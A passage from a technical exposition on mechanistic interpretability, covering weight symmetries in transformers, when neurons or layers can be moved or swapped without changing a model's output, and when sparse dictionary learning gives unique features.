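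RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, so an arbitrary rotation of the activations would generally change the model's function. *QuaRot* (2024) prevents this by merging the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. It uses the rotation to spread out very large values concentrated in a few coordinates, which make rounding the model's numbers to four bits work badly. The rotation leaves the unrounded model's function unchanged.

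LayerNorm, the older normalization step that GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an arbitrary rotation would move this direction. Only rotations that keep it fixed are therefore symmetries of the original network. SliceGPT rewrites the network so that all rotations are symmetries. It moves the mean subtraction into the neighbouring matrices and replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

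Gong and colleagues checked these conditions on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters by measuring the largest change in its next-token predictions. A shared rotation had essentially no effect with RMSNorm and a very small one with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed the predictions much more.

Layers can't have separate rotations because of the skip connection, which carries the stream past a layer so the layer's output can be added to it. Suppose the stream is rotated by $R_\ell$ before layer $\ell$ and should be rotated by $R_{\ell+1}$ after it. The layer can write its output in the new coordinates, but the old stream must also change from $R_\ell x$ to $R_{\ell+1}x$, which requires the matrix $R_{\ell+1}R_\ell^\top$. A standard skip connection copies the stream unaltered, so the two rotations must be equal. *Transformer models are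 gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that adding a matrix to each skip connection would let every layer have its own rotation. This would change the architecture, and the matrices would add as many parameters as degrees of freedom, so there would be no net gain.

This restriction helps when circuit units span layers. All layers share one coordinate system, up to a single overall rotation, so it makes sense to ask whether layers 3 and 20 write in the same direction. The question would have no answer if each layer could rotate its coordinates separately.

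### Counting the free dimensions in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its stream has 768 coordinates. Each of the 144 heads allows one invertible 64-by-64 matrix between queries and keys and another between values and outputs:

$$144 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648.$$

Rotations of a 768-dimensional space that keep the all-ones direction in place are rotations of the remaining 767 dimensions, which have

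$$\tfrac12 \times 767 \times 766 = 293{,}761$$

free dimensions. The total is 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the 117 million parameters in van Nierop's table. Reordering neurons or heads adds nothing, because it jumps between separate points in weight space instead of moving along a continuous path.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end. Merging the final learned scales into that matrix requires two separate copies, so the full set of rotations in the count applies to the version of GPT-2 with two matrices.

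Van Nierop says that his group may be incomplete, and it leaves out a redundancy in the key biases. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector to every key in a head, which shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount. Such shifts don't change the output of softmax, as Zhao and colleagues note in their list of symmetries. The key biases can therefore take any value without changing the model's function, which adds 64 dimensions per head, or 9,216 in all.

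His figure for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 201 million, is instead too high, because the formula ignores RoPE, which LLaMA uses. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, each of size 128, so RoPE reduces the query-key part from about 84 million dimensions to about 0.66 million, and the total to roughly 118 million.

These percentages understate how much the weights can vary, because a redundancy of 1.3% does not fix the other 98.7% of the weights. A single change of basis can alter every entry of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and rotating the residual stream alters almost every matrix in the model.

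### Whether these are all the symmetries

For a single attention layer, the answer is almost always yes. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, considered two sets of weights that give the same output on every input sequence of every length. They proved that the two sets differ only in the order of the heads and in the choice of $M$ and $N$ for each head, provided that:

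- the head size is no larger than the stream;
- the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ have the highest rank that the head size allows;
- no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product.

The proof uses the result that if the outputs of heads with different query-key products add up to zero on every input, each output must be zero. Subtracting one layer from the other gives such a sum, so every head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same two products. The rank condition ensures that the matrices multiplied to form each product are unique up to an invertible matrix.

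The condition on distinct heads excludes a case much like the French one. Two heads with the same query-key product attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, so only the sum of their value-output products matters. If both write the same thing, the weights could be changed so that one head contributes nine tenths of the sum and the other one tenth. The rank condition excludes heads with unused dimensions. For example, if a head's queries have no component along some direction, its key weights along that direction can take any value.

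Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions with probability 1, but training does not choose weights at random, so a trained model may not meet them. The problem can also arise in practice when two heads attend in nearly the same way, even if they are not identical, because part of the computation can then be moved from one to the other with little effect on the output.

Later work extends the theorem to newer designs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that with RoPE, under similar conditions, the order of the heads, one complex number per plane and the value-output matrices $N$ account for every weight change that leaves the function unchanged. Nguyen and Montúfar prove a local version for grouped-query attention without RoPE, which covers weight settings close to a given one.

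According to Zhao and colleagues, two-layer ReLU MLPs have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons, except in a degenerate case, but deeper ones can have hidden symmetries. In the simplest kind, a neuron never activates, so its weights can change freely as long as it stays inactive. In one experiment in their survey, hidden symmetries became rarer as networks got wider and more common as they got deeper.

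Nobody has proved a matching result for a whole transformer, and Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Part of the difficulty is that the theorems for attention cover every possible input to a layer, while a layer inside a network receives only what earlier steps can produce. For instance, after LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the coordinates always sum to zero. If we ignore LayerNorm's learned scales and shifts, adding the same number to every entry in a row of $W_Q$ therefore has no effect on the network, even though it would change the layer's behavior on other inputs.

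Nguyen and Montúfar identify a condition, compositional identifiability, under which a network would have no symmetries beyond those of its parts. The condition is that two settings of a network's weights compute the same function only if each part computes the same function under both settings. Transformers fail this condition if the parts are layers, because rotating the residual stream changes each layer's function but not the network's.

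Tran, Bui and colleagues took six-layer image and text models, reset the first attention layer, and retrained only that layer from different random starts. Averaging the weights of two retrained copies usually gives a higher loss than either copy has, because their coordinates do not match. Reordering the heads to match still left between 62% and 91% of this rise in loss. Matching the bases inside each head as well reduced the rise to about a tenth of its original size. Much of the apparent difference between the retrained layers was therefore a difference in coordinates. When the team retrained entire models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, matching no longer removed the rise in loss. The models may have learned different computations, or the matching may have missed symmetries or failed to find the best alignment.

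### What the symmetries preserve

A circuit unit is safe from these symmetries if its definition uses only quantities that they preserve.

| Change to the weights | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or heads | The collection of neurons or heads, without its order |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | The product $w^{\text{out}}(w^{\text{in}})^\top$ |
| New basis for queries and keys | $W_Q^\top W_K$, or with RoPE, $W_Q^\top \Theta_\Delta W_K$ at every offset |
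| New basis for values and outputs | $W_O W_V$ |
| Rotating the residual stream | Lengths, angles and dot products of directions in the stream |

With RoPE, the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is not enough to describe a head, because in the two-dimensional example the score at another offset changed while that product stayed the same. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) therefore treats the whole family of products, one for each offset, as the observable structure of a head.

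Rotating the stream does change the entries of these products. A query-key product $A$ becomes $RAR^\top$, which is the same map in rotated coordinates. Its rank, its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions) and the score it assigns to any two tokens stay the same. But a large entry in, say, row 5, column 12 depends on the choice of coordinates, and another rotation would spread it over many entries.

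Some common measurements, such as the size of a weight matrix or of its gradient, can change when the function does not. For example, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves a head's function unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to $W_Q$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* warns that a ranking of heads by gradient size may therefore change even though no head behaves differently. A method that splits $W_Q$ into simple pieces can also give different results unless it takes $W_K$ into account, because a change of basis can make simple pieces look complicated.

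In the French case, by contrast, rotating the stream or rescaling the neurons cannot turn one wiring into the other. The connection from the first neuron to the second is zero in the parallel version and 1 in the chain version. Rotation preserves both numbers, and rescaling multiplies them by a positive factor, so a zero connection stays zero and a positive one stays positive. Turning one wiring into the other requires a change that alters what a layer receives from the layers before it.

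## When a computation can be moved to another layer

Symmetries within a layer never change which layer performs a computation. Under some conditions, however, an analyst can move a neuron from one layer to a later one without changing the network's output. The move changes the residual stream between the two layers, so it works only if nothing there depends on the neuron's output.

### Moving one neuron

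Take a network of MLP layers joined by a residual stream, with no attention and no normalization. A neuron in layer $\ell$ has reading direction $r$, bias $b$ and writing direction $w$, so it adds $s\,w$ to the stream, where

$$s = \sigma(r \cdot x_\ell + b).$$

To move it to a later layer $m$, we delete it from layer $\ell$ and give a neuron in layer $m$ the same $r$, $b$ and $w$. The output stays the same on every input if:

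- no other neuron in layers $\ell$ to $m-1$ writes along $r$;
- no neuron in layers $\ell+1$ to $m$ reads along $w$;
- layer $m$ has a spare neuron, such as one whose writing weights are all zero.

The condition on writing starts at layer $\ell$ because the other neurons in that layer write to the stream before layer $m$ reads it. The condition on reading includes layer $m$ because all its neurons read the stream before any of them writes to it.

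The proof compares the altered network's stream with the original. Between layers $\ell$ and $m$, the altered stream is $x_k - s\,w$ instead of $x_k$. A neuron there with reading direction $r'$ reads $r' \cdot x_k - s\,(r' \cdot w)$, which equals $r' \cdot x_k$ because $r' \cdot w = 0$. Its activation and what it writes are therefore unchanged. None of these neurons writes along $r$, so the moved neuron reads the same value in layer $m$ as it did in layer $\ell$. It writes $s\,w$, and from then on the two streams are equal. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two neurons could write opposite amounts along $r$ that cancel out.

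Suppose the stream has four coordinates, $(a, b, c, y)$. A neuron in layer 1 adds $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ to $y$. When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is their logical AND. Layer 2 has one neuron, which adds $\text{ReLU}(c)$ to $c$, and layer 3 has a spare neuron. The table shows the stream's values when $a=b=1$ and $c=2$.

| | AND neuron in layer 1 | Moved to layer 3 | 30% in layer 1, 70% in layer 3 |
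|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0.3) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 4, 1) | (1, 1, 4, 0) | (1, 1, 4, 0.3) |
| After layer 3 | (1, 1, 4, 1) | (1, 1, 4, 1) | (1, 1, 4, 1) |

If the layer 2 neuron added its result to $a$ as well as to $c$, then $a$ would be 3 by layer 3, and the moved neuron would output $3+1-1=3$ instead of 1. If instead the layer 2 neuron read $c+y$ rather than $c$, it would read 3 in the original network and raise $c$ to 5, but after the move it would read 2 and raise $c$ only to 4.

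### Splitting a neuron between layers

The last column of the table shows that the neuron can also be split between two layers. One copy in layer $\ell$ writes $\alpha s\,w$, and another in layer $m$ writes $(1-\alpha)s\,w$. These sum to the original write $s\,w$ for any $\alpha$, so there is a continuous family of networks with the same output. Each additional layer that meets the conditions adds another free parameter.

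Splitting a neuron between layers, unlike moving it completely, requires that the neuron not write along its own reading direction. Suppose the AND neuron added its result to $a$ as well as to $y$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the copy in layer 1 would raise $a$ to 1.3. The copy in layer 3 would then compute 1.3 and write $0.7 \times 1.3 = 0.91$, so $y$ would end at 1.21 instead of 1.

The computation can be moved gradually from one layer to the other. While the spare neuron's writing weights are zero, its reading weights can change freely until they match $r$. Then $\alpha$ can decrease continuously from 1 to 0. The training loss is constant along this path, so the data provide no basis for preferring either layer.

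Weight decay does not necessarily determine the split either. Suppose a ReLU neuron's reading weights, including its bias, have length $p$ and its writing weights have length $q$. Multiplying the reading weights by a positive constant and dividing the writing weights by the same constant leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, and can reduce the penalty from $p^2+q^2$ to $2pq$ at best. Rescaling the two copies in the same way reduces their penalties to $2p\alpha q$ and $2p(1-\alpha)q$, which also add up to $2pq$. The minimum total penalty is therefore the same for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

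In the parallel wiring of the French case, the three neurons are equal shares of one such neuron. All of them read $u$, and none of them writes along $u$ or reads $v$. We could gather them into one layer or one neuron without changing what later layers receive. In the chain wiring, the second neuron reads $v$, so we cannot move the first past it.

The two networks in the table produce the same output but have different intermediate activations. After layer 2, the stream contains the AND in one network and a zero in the other. A sparse autoencoder trained at that point could learn an AND feature for the first network but not for the second. Whether layer 1 computes the AND therefore depends on the particular set of weights.

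### Why the move is only approximate in language models

Normalization interferes with the move because it makes a neuron's input depend on the length of the whole stream. Suppose each layer applies RMSNorm to its input, and the stream still goes from $(1,1,2,0)$ at layer 1 to $(1,1,4,0)$ at layer 3. After normalization, $a+b$ is about 1.63 at layer 1 and 0.94 at layer 3. The AND neuron has a threshold of 1, so it fires in layer 1 but not in layer 3.

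Multiplying the neuron's reading weights by $\sqrt{3}$ corrects the error on this input but creates one on others. If $c=0$, the stream does not grow between the two layers, and the corrected neuron outputs about 3.90 instead of 1.83. Removing the neuron's write also changes the length of the stream slightly, which affects every reading between the two layers.

These errors are smaller where the stream changes little from layer to layer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and stayed low until the last few layers. Neighbouring layers in that stretch normalize by nearly the same factor, so normalization is a smaller obstacle there than in early layers.

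Attention adds more conditions. Heads between the old and new positions, including those in layer $m$, which come before its MLP, must not write along $r$ or read along $w$. A head can also carry $w$ from this token to a later one, so the neuron's result must also be unused at later tokens.

Even without normalization or attention, the conditions hold only for special weights, because each condition requires a dot product to be exactly zero. Randomly drawn weights meet this requirement with probability zero. Theorems that list a network's symmetries for "almost all" weights allow such exceptions, so they do not rule out movable neurons.

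The conditions for an exact move are hard to meet in GPT-2 small. A neuron in one of its MLP layers can be moved exactly only if the other 3,071 neurons in that layer all write in directions orthogonal to its reading direction. This is impossible if their writing directions span the 768-dimensional residual stream, because no nonzero direction is then orthogonal to all of them.

An approximate move has much weaker requirements than an exact one. On a given text, only the active neurons write, and only their total write along $r$ matters. A trained model could have many neurons that would cause little change if moved to another layer, even though none of them meets the exact conditions. Theorems about exact symmetries do not show how common such neurons are.

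### Cross-layer superposition and multi-step circuits

Groups of neurons can sometimes be moved together. Suppose a network receives 1,000 yes/no inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. There are 499,500 pairs, but 1,000 ReLU neurons can compute all the ANDs approximately. Each neuron reads a random tenth of the inputs, adds them up and subtracts 1. About ten neurons read both inputs in any given pair, and the network's answer for that pair is the average of their outputs.

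When all other inputs are off, the ten neurons all output 1 if both members of the pair are on and 0 if only one is. Other active inputs cause errors. For example, about one in ten of the neurons that read inputs 1 and 3 also reads input 2. When inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 3 is off, that neuron outputs 1, so the answer for inputs 1 and 3 is about 0.1 instead of 0.

The inputs and answers can be kept in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. No neuron then writes to the input subspace or reads from the answer subspace, so every neuron can move freely between layers. Scattering the single layer's neurons at random over ten layers therefore leaves the final answers exactly the same.

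The ten neurons that compute the AND of inputs 1 and 2 may be spread across six or seven layers, and each also contributes to thousands of other answers. Halfway through the network, perhaps three of a pair's neurons have written their results to the residual stream, or perhaps seven. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream at that point would probably find a mixture of partially computed answers.

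In cross-layer superposition, neurons in several layers jointly compute features by adding their contributions, as one large layer would. The usual limits on superposition concern how many features fit into one activation space or one layer. Shi and colleagues found no published limit on the number of features that several layers can compute together.

In a multi-step circuit, by contrast, a later layer reads and transforms an intermediate result. Let layer 1 compute $y = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ as before, and let layer 2 compute $z = \text{ReLU}(y+c-1)$, which is the AND of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Moving the neuron that computes $y$ into layer 2 breaks the circuit, because $y$ is still zero when layer 2 reads it. With all three inputs on, $z$ would be 0 instead of 1.

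A multi-step circuit can still be partly movable, because its steps must happen in order but don't have to be in particular layers. In a ten-layer network, the two steps could be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 9, or 6 and 7, provided nothing in between interferes. On yes/no inputs, a single neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ gives the same $z$ without computing $y$. A cross-layer transcoder can in this way match a circuit's outputs while leaving out one of its steps.

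### Two tests

Researchers have proposed two ways to tell these arrangements apart. The subspace test checks whether the two layers write their results in different subspaces. If the two directions are largely orthogonal, the earlier result is a candidate for a separate intermediate step. The hand-off test removes the earlier layer's write from the later layer's input but leaves it in the residual stream for everything else. This should change the later layer's output and break the behaviour if that layer transforms the earlier result, but should leave the output unchanged if the two layers compute a feature jointly.

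Unlike the hand-off test, ordinary ablation also removes the earlier write from the output. In the parallel French wiring, ablating one of the three neurons removes a third of the signal, while cutting the hand-offs removes none of it.

Both tests correctly classify the examples above. In the scattered AND network, all the answers lie in one subspace and cutting every hand-off has no effect. In the three-input AND, $y$ and $z$ lie along different axes, and $z$ drops to 0 when layer 2 cannot read $y$.

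The subspace test is unreliable by itself because it ignores what the later layer reads. For example, one layer might write "this is French" and a later one "this is a question", in orthogonal directions, without the later layer using the earlier result. The two features are unrelated, and only the hand-off test shows that they do not form a circuit.

The tests give conflicting results when a later layer amplifies a feature it reads. In the chain version of the French case, all three neurons write along $v$, so the subspace test points to joint computation. Cutting all the hand-offs leaves only the first neuron's $\tfrac{a}{3}$, so the hand-off test points to a multi-step circuit. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in features that build up over many layers.

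Whether amplification counts as a separate step depends on what it does. In the French chain, the two amplifying neurons only increase the size of the output. We could delete them and make the first neuron write $a\,v$, and later layers would receive the same total. But suppose we add a layer after the scattered AND network that reads each answer $t$ and adds $5\,\text{ReLU}(t-0.2)$ in the same direction. A correct answer of 1 grows to 5 while a stray 0.1 stays at 0.1, so the relative error falls from 10% to 2%. This layer must come after the neurons that compute the answers, because it takes their finished average as input. It is therefore a real second step, but the subspace test misses it because the direction never changes.

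Opposing writes are hard to classify for a similar reason. In two of the four models shown in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), but not the other two, neighbouring layers in roughly the first two thirds of the network tend to write in opposite directions. Opposite vectors lie on the same line, so the subspace test counts them as one feature. The later layer may be reading the earlier write and undoing part of it, or both layers may be responding independently to the stream before them. Measuring the similarity of the written vectors cannot show which is happening, but a hand-off test could.

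When the subspaces overlap only partly, neither test has a clear threshold. Suppose two layers write in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A unit-length write by the earlier layer then has a component of 0.6 along the later layer's direction and 0.8 perpendicular to it. The earlier result has a use of its own if the weights of some later layer read the perpendicular component. Otherwise, the two layers are in effect building one feature.

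A small overlap between what one layer writes and what the next reads can have a large or small effect, depending on the input. For example, suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 reads its own input plus 0.2 times an earlier layer's result, which equals 1. If its own input is 3, removing the earlier result lowers the neuron's output from 2.2 to 2.0. If its own input is 0.9, the same change lowers the output from 0.1 to 0, switching the neuron off. Superposition makes some overlap almost unavoidable, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in size. A researcher therefore has to decide how large an effect must be, and on which inputs, to count as a hand-off between layers.

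### Reordering and parallelizing the layers of real models

None of these experiments surveyed a large model neuron by neuron for movable computation, but *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) moved whole layers in Llama 2 7B, which has 32, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next one. Lower is better, and the unaltered model had a perplexity of 6.2.

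Shuffling layers 15 to 25 at random raised it to 9.1. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel, so that they all read the same stream, raised it to 9.3. Running layers in parallel only in neighbouring pairs gave 9.1 even when the pairs covered layers 4 to 29. Groups of three worked less well than pairs, and shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more damage.

Running two layers in parallel applies the hand-off test to a whole layer, because it removes the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input but keeps both outputs. Calvo González and colleagues interpret the result as several layers working at the same level of abstraction. That fits cross-layer superposition in the middle of the network, but only as an approximation. Exact symmetries would have left perplexity at 6.2, but it rose by almost half, which is substantial for a language model.

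Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the hand-off directly and found more dependence between layers. If $g_i(h)$ is everything that layer $i$ adds to a stream $h$, the effect of layer $i$ on a later layer $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

The vector $\delta$ is zero when layer $j$ writes the same thing with or without layer $i$'s contribution. In seven models with released training checkpoints, the length of $\delta$ for neighbouring layers averaged between 0.52 and 0.80 of the length of the later layer's write. At the start of training, or at the earliest checkpoint available, it was 0.30 to 0.43. Since even untrained layers affect one another this much, a nonzero $\delta$ alone is weak evidence of a meaningful step. The growth of $\delta$ during training is more informative.

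Kim and Lim also isolated effects that need several layers at once by subtracting everything that smaller groups of those layers produce. For groups of six, this joint effect grew from 0.02–0.07 of the last layer's write to 0.37–1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because the parts can partly cancel. Deleting the joint effect from the stream did more damage than deleting a random vector of the same length in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For pairs of layers in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the joint effect multiplied perplexity by 6.6, compared with 3.0 for the random vector.

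For a pair of layers, deleting $\delta$ is the same operation as running the layers in parallel:

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big) - \delta_{ij}(h) = h + g_i(h) + g_j(h).$$

The two sets of results therefore differ by a surprising amount. Calvo González and colleagues ran 13 pairs in parallel and multiplied perplexity by about 1.5. Kim and Lim's deletions for a single pair multiplied it by 2.3 in Amber-7B, a model of similar size, and by 218 in the small OLMo-1B. The models and texts differ, and Kim and Lim measured pairs throughout the network, while Calvo González and colleagues did not change the fragile first and last layers. Sensitive early layers may account for much of the difference, in which case both results are compatible with strong dependence near the input and weaker dependence in the middle.

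### Swapping, replacing and skipping

Exchanging two layers and replacing one with a copy of the other give different information, because cross-layer superposition can make layers exchangeable without making them redundant. In the scattered AND network, exchanging two layers would have no effect because the order of the neurons does not matter, but replacing one with a copy of the other would cause damage because the network would lose some neurons and have others twice.

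Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, ran both tests and measured the change in next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the pairs tested, exchanging layers never changed predictions more than replacement did. In Pythia-1.4B, the lowest divergence for any pair was 0.023 for exchange and 0.107 for replacement. Exchange also changed Qwen3-8B's predictions much less than replacement did, and no neighbouring pair had a replacement divergence below 0.10. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.05, so most of its layers could replace a neighbour with little change in predictions.

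Cross-layer superposition predicts the pattern in Qwen and Pythia, but two layers with unrelated functions would also produce it. If one layer identifies the language and the next identifies the topic, they can be swapped because neither needs the other's result, even though they compute separate features. Exchangeability is evidence that the later layer doesn't use the earlier layer's output, but it doesn't show whether the two layers share any computation.

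*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) goes further and argues, from how hidden states change with depth, that most layers act like members of an ensemble whose results the model averages. Members of an ensemble do similar work, so this is closer to the parallel French wiring than to the scattered AND network. The small replacement divergences in Llama-3.1-8B fit this account better than the larger ones in Qwen3-8B do, so the balance between similar and complementary layers may vary between models.

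Skipping a layer is a less direct test, since it removes both the layer's own contribution and every hand-off from it. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped each layer in turn, except the first and last. On general text, this changed the most likely next token at about 13% of positions in OLMo-2 7B and 27% in the 1B version at the end of the training they studied. They caution that these effects do not identify circuits. Each skip should have little effect if the model's features are spread thinly over many layers, but also if the skipped layer contains a circuit that is rarely used.

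Csordás and colleagues measured how skipping a layer affects later layers separately from how it affects the output. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network only slightly changed what later layers added to the residual stream, yet the final prediction depended on these second-half layers about as much as on earlier ones. They concluded that the later layers make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction. They used only ten arithmetic problems, but they recorded the largest effect across tokens and problems rather than the average, which could have hidden an occasional strong dependence.

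When linear maps were trained between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper, independently trained one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as would happen if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. This is consistent with training being able to put the same step in different layers, although two models with similar representations could still compute them differently.

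Layers may also seem independent because their writes are small. In late layers, each write is small compared with the stream, so removing one barely changes what the next layer reads, even if that layer uses it. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) explains that normalizing before each layer lets the stream grow with depth until deep layers leave it nearly unchanged. Exchanging two such layers would do little harm whatever they compute, so the size of a write needs separate attention. Tao and colleagues found that skipping a layer of Pythia-160M had a larger effect at a late checkpoint than at an early one because the missing write had become larger relative to the stream. When they matched the relative size of the disturbance at both checkpoints, the later one responded slightly less.

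Averages over whole layers can also hide the circuits that matter most for an explanation. A layer contains thousands of neurons, and a few may pass on an intermediate result while the rest could work in almost any nearby layer. If a circuit is needed for only one token in a thousand, breaking it hardly affects perplexity. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such circuits when they removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. Most pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B showed little direct effect on later tokens, but a few showed a much larger one, and some of those pairs were far apart.

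## When sparsity makes a decomposition unique within one layer

The strongest uniqueness results for learned features come from dictionary learning, the statistical method behind sparse autoencoders, and they apply to activations recorded at one place in a model. Put the recorded activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. The aim is to write

$$X = DZ,$$

where the columns of the dictionary $D$ are unit-length feature directions. Each column of $Z$, called a code, lists how active every feature is on one input.

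Without further restrictions, this factorization is never unique, because any invertible matrix $M$ can remix the features as before:

$$DZ = (DM)(M^{-1}Z),$$

so $DM$ is another dictionary that fits equally well, once its columns have been rescaled to unit length. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that a linear autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input has this problem. It finds the right subspace but not the directions within it.

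Limiting the number of active features can remove the freedom to choose different feature directions. Suppose "French" and "question" have orthogonal directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and every text in the data is either French or a question but not both. Each text then has one active feature. If we replace $d_2$ with $d_1+d_2$, a question needs two, because $d_2 = -d_1 + (d_1+d_2)$. If only one feature may be active at a time, we can only reorder or rescale the features.

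### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Most sparse autoencoders have more features than dimensions, so some features are weighted sums of others. A vector can then have several codes even when the dictionary is fixed. Whether it can have several sparse codes depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k,$$

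no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active features each.

If two such codes, $z$ and $z'$, give the same vector, then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If the codes differed, those entries would pick out $2k$ or fewer dependent columns, which the condition rules out. The condition is also necessary when codes may contain negative numbers, because moving half the terms of any dependence among $2k$ columns to the other side of the equation gives two codes for one vector.

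For a two-dimensional example, add a third feature, "French question", to the first two:

$$d_1 = (1,0), \qquad d_2 = (0,1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

No two of these vectors are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. With $k=1$, the condition holds because $3>2$. For example, $(2,2)$ has only one code with a single active feature, $2\sqrt2\,d_3$.

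With $k=2$, the condition fails because $3<4$. The vector $(3,1)$ now has two codes:

$$(3,1) = 3d_1 + d_2 = 2d_1 + \sqrt2\,d_3.$$

One code represents the text as strongly French and weakly a question, while the other represents it as less strongly French and also a "French question". Both codes are exact and use two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different features.

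In $d$ dimensions, the spark is at most $d+1$, and a randomly drawn dictionary with more than $d$ columns reaches this maximum with probability 1. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, that would guarantee uniqueness with up to 384 active features. But learned dictionaries are not random, and computing the spark is intractable for large ones.

The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns, is easier to compute than the spark. If $\mu(2k-1)<1$, the spark exceeds $2k$. This test is too strict for typical autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues use 4,096 features in 768 dimensions with 40 active at a time, so $\mu$ would have to be below 0.013, but any set of 4,096 directions in that space has a coherence of at least about 0.03.

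A third condition, the restricted isometry property, also covers noisy data. It requires that for every sparse code $z$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

If this holds with $\delta<1$ for all codes with up to $2k$ active features, the spark condition follows, and a small change in the vector can only slightly change its code. Checking it directly would require testing every combination of $2k$ features.

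### Learning the dictionary

An autoencoder has to learn its dictionary, and the spark condition is not enough to make that dictionary unique. Suppose every French text in the data is also a question, with the two features present in varying proportions. The activations then fill the plane spanned by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane describe them with two active features. More data of the same kind would not help. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that derives a unique dictionary from the spark condition without requiring varied data, and this example shows why that derivation fails.

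Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on the consistency of autoencoder features, adapt an older theorem that includes a data requirement. For a dictionary of $m$ features, there is a set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

codes that is varied enough to settle the matter. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting vectors exactly with $k$ active features, they are the same up to order and scale.

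For 4,096 features with 40 active, the formula gives more than $10^{194}$ codes. In practice, much less data can be enough. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 vectors from 16 known features, three active at a time, far fewer than the 940,800 the formula gives. They trained a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true feature directions.

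Real autoencoders do not reconstruct exactly, so Nelson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates some error. It concerns two autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data. Their features match one to one, with nearly the same directions and activations apart from order and sign, if:

- the features active on any two inputs, taken together, satisfy the restricted isometry property;
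- for every feature, some two inputs have only that feature in common, and no two features always occur together;
- whenever a given set of features is active, their strengths vary in all $k$ dimensions;
- both autoencoders reconstruct every input to within a small error;
- the activations are bounded, and each code is the best least-squares fit for its active features.

The mismatch between the autoencoders goes to zero as the error does, with the other quantities fixed. The condition on strengths replaces an earlier one that Nelson and colleagues found was too weak when they formalized the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

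The theorem permits only a tiny error, which shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. When $k=40$, the bound in the proof is less than $10^{-30}$ of the length of the longest activation. On unit-length activations from Pythia-160M, the paper's TopK autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.166, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.4 of the activation length. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this autoencoder. Two training runs could still learn the same decomposition, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

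### Agreement between training runs

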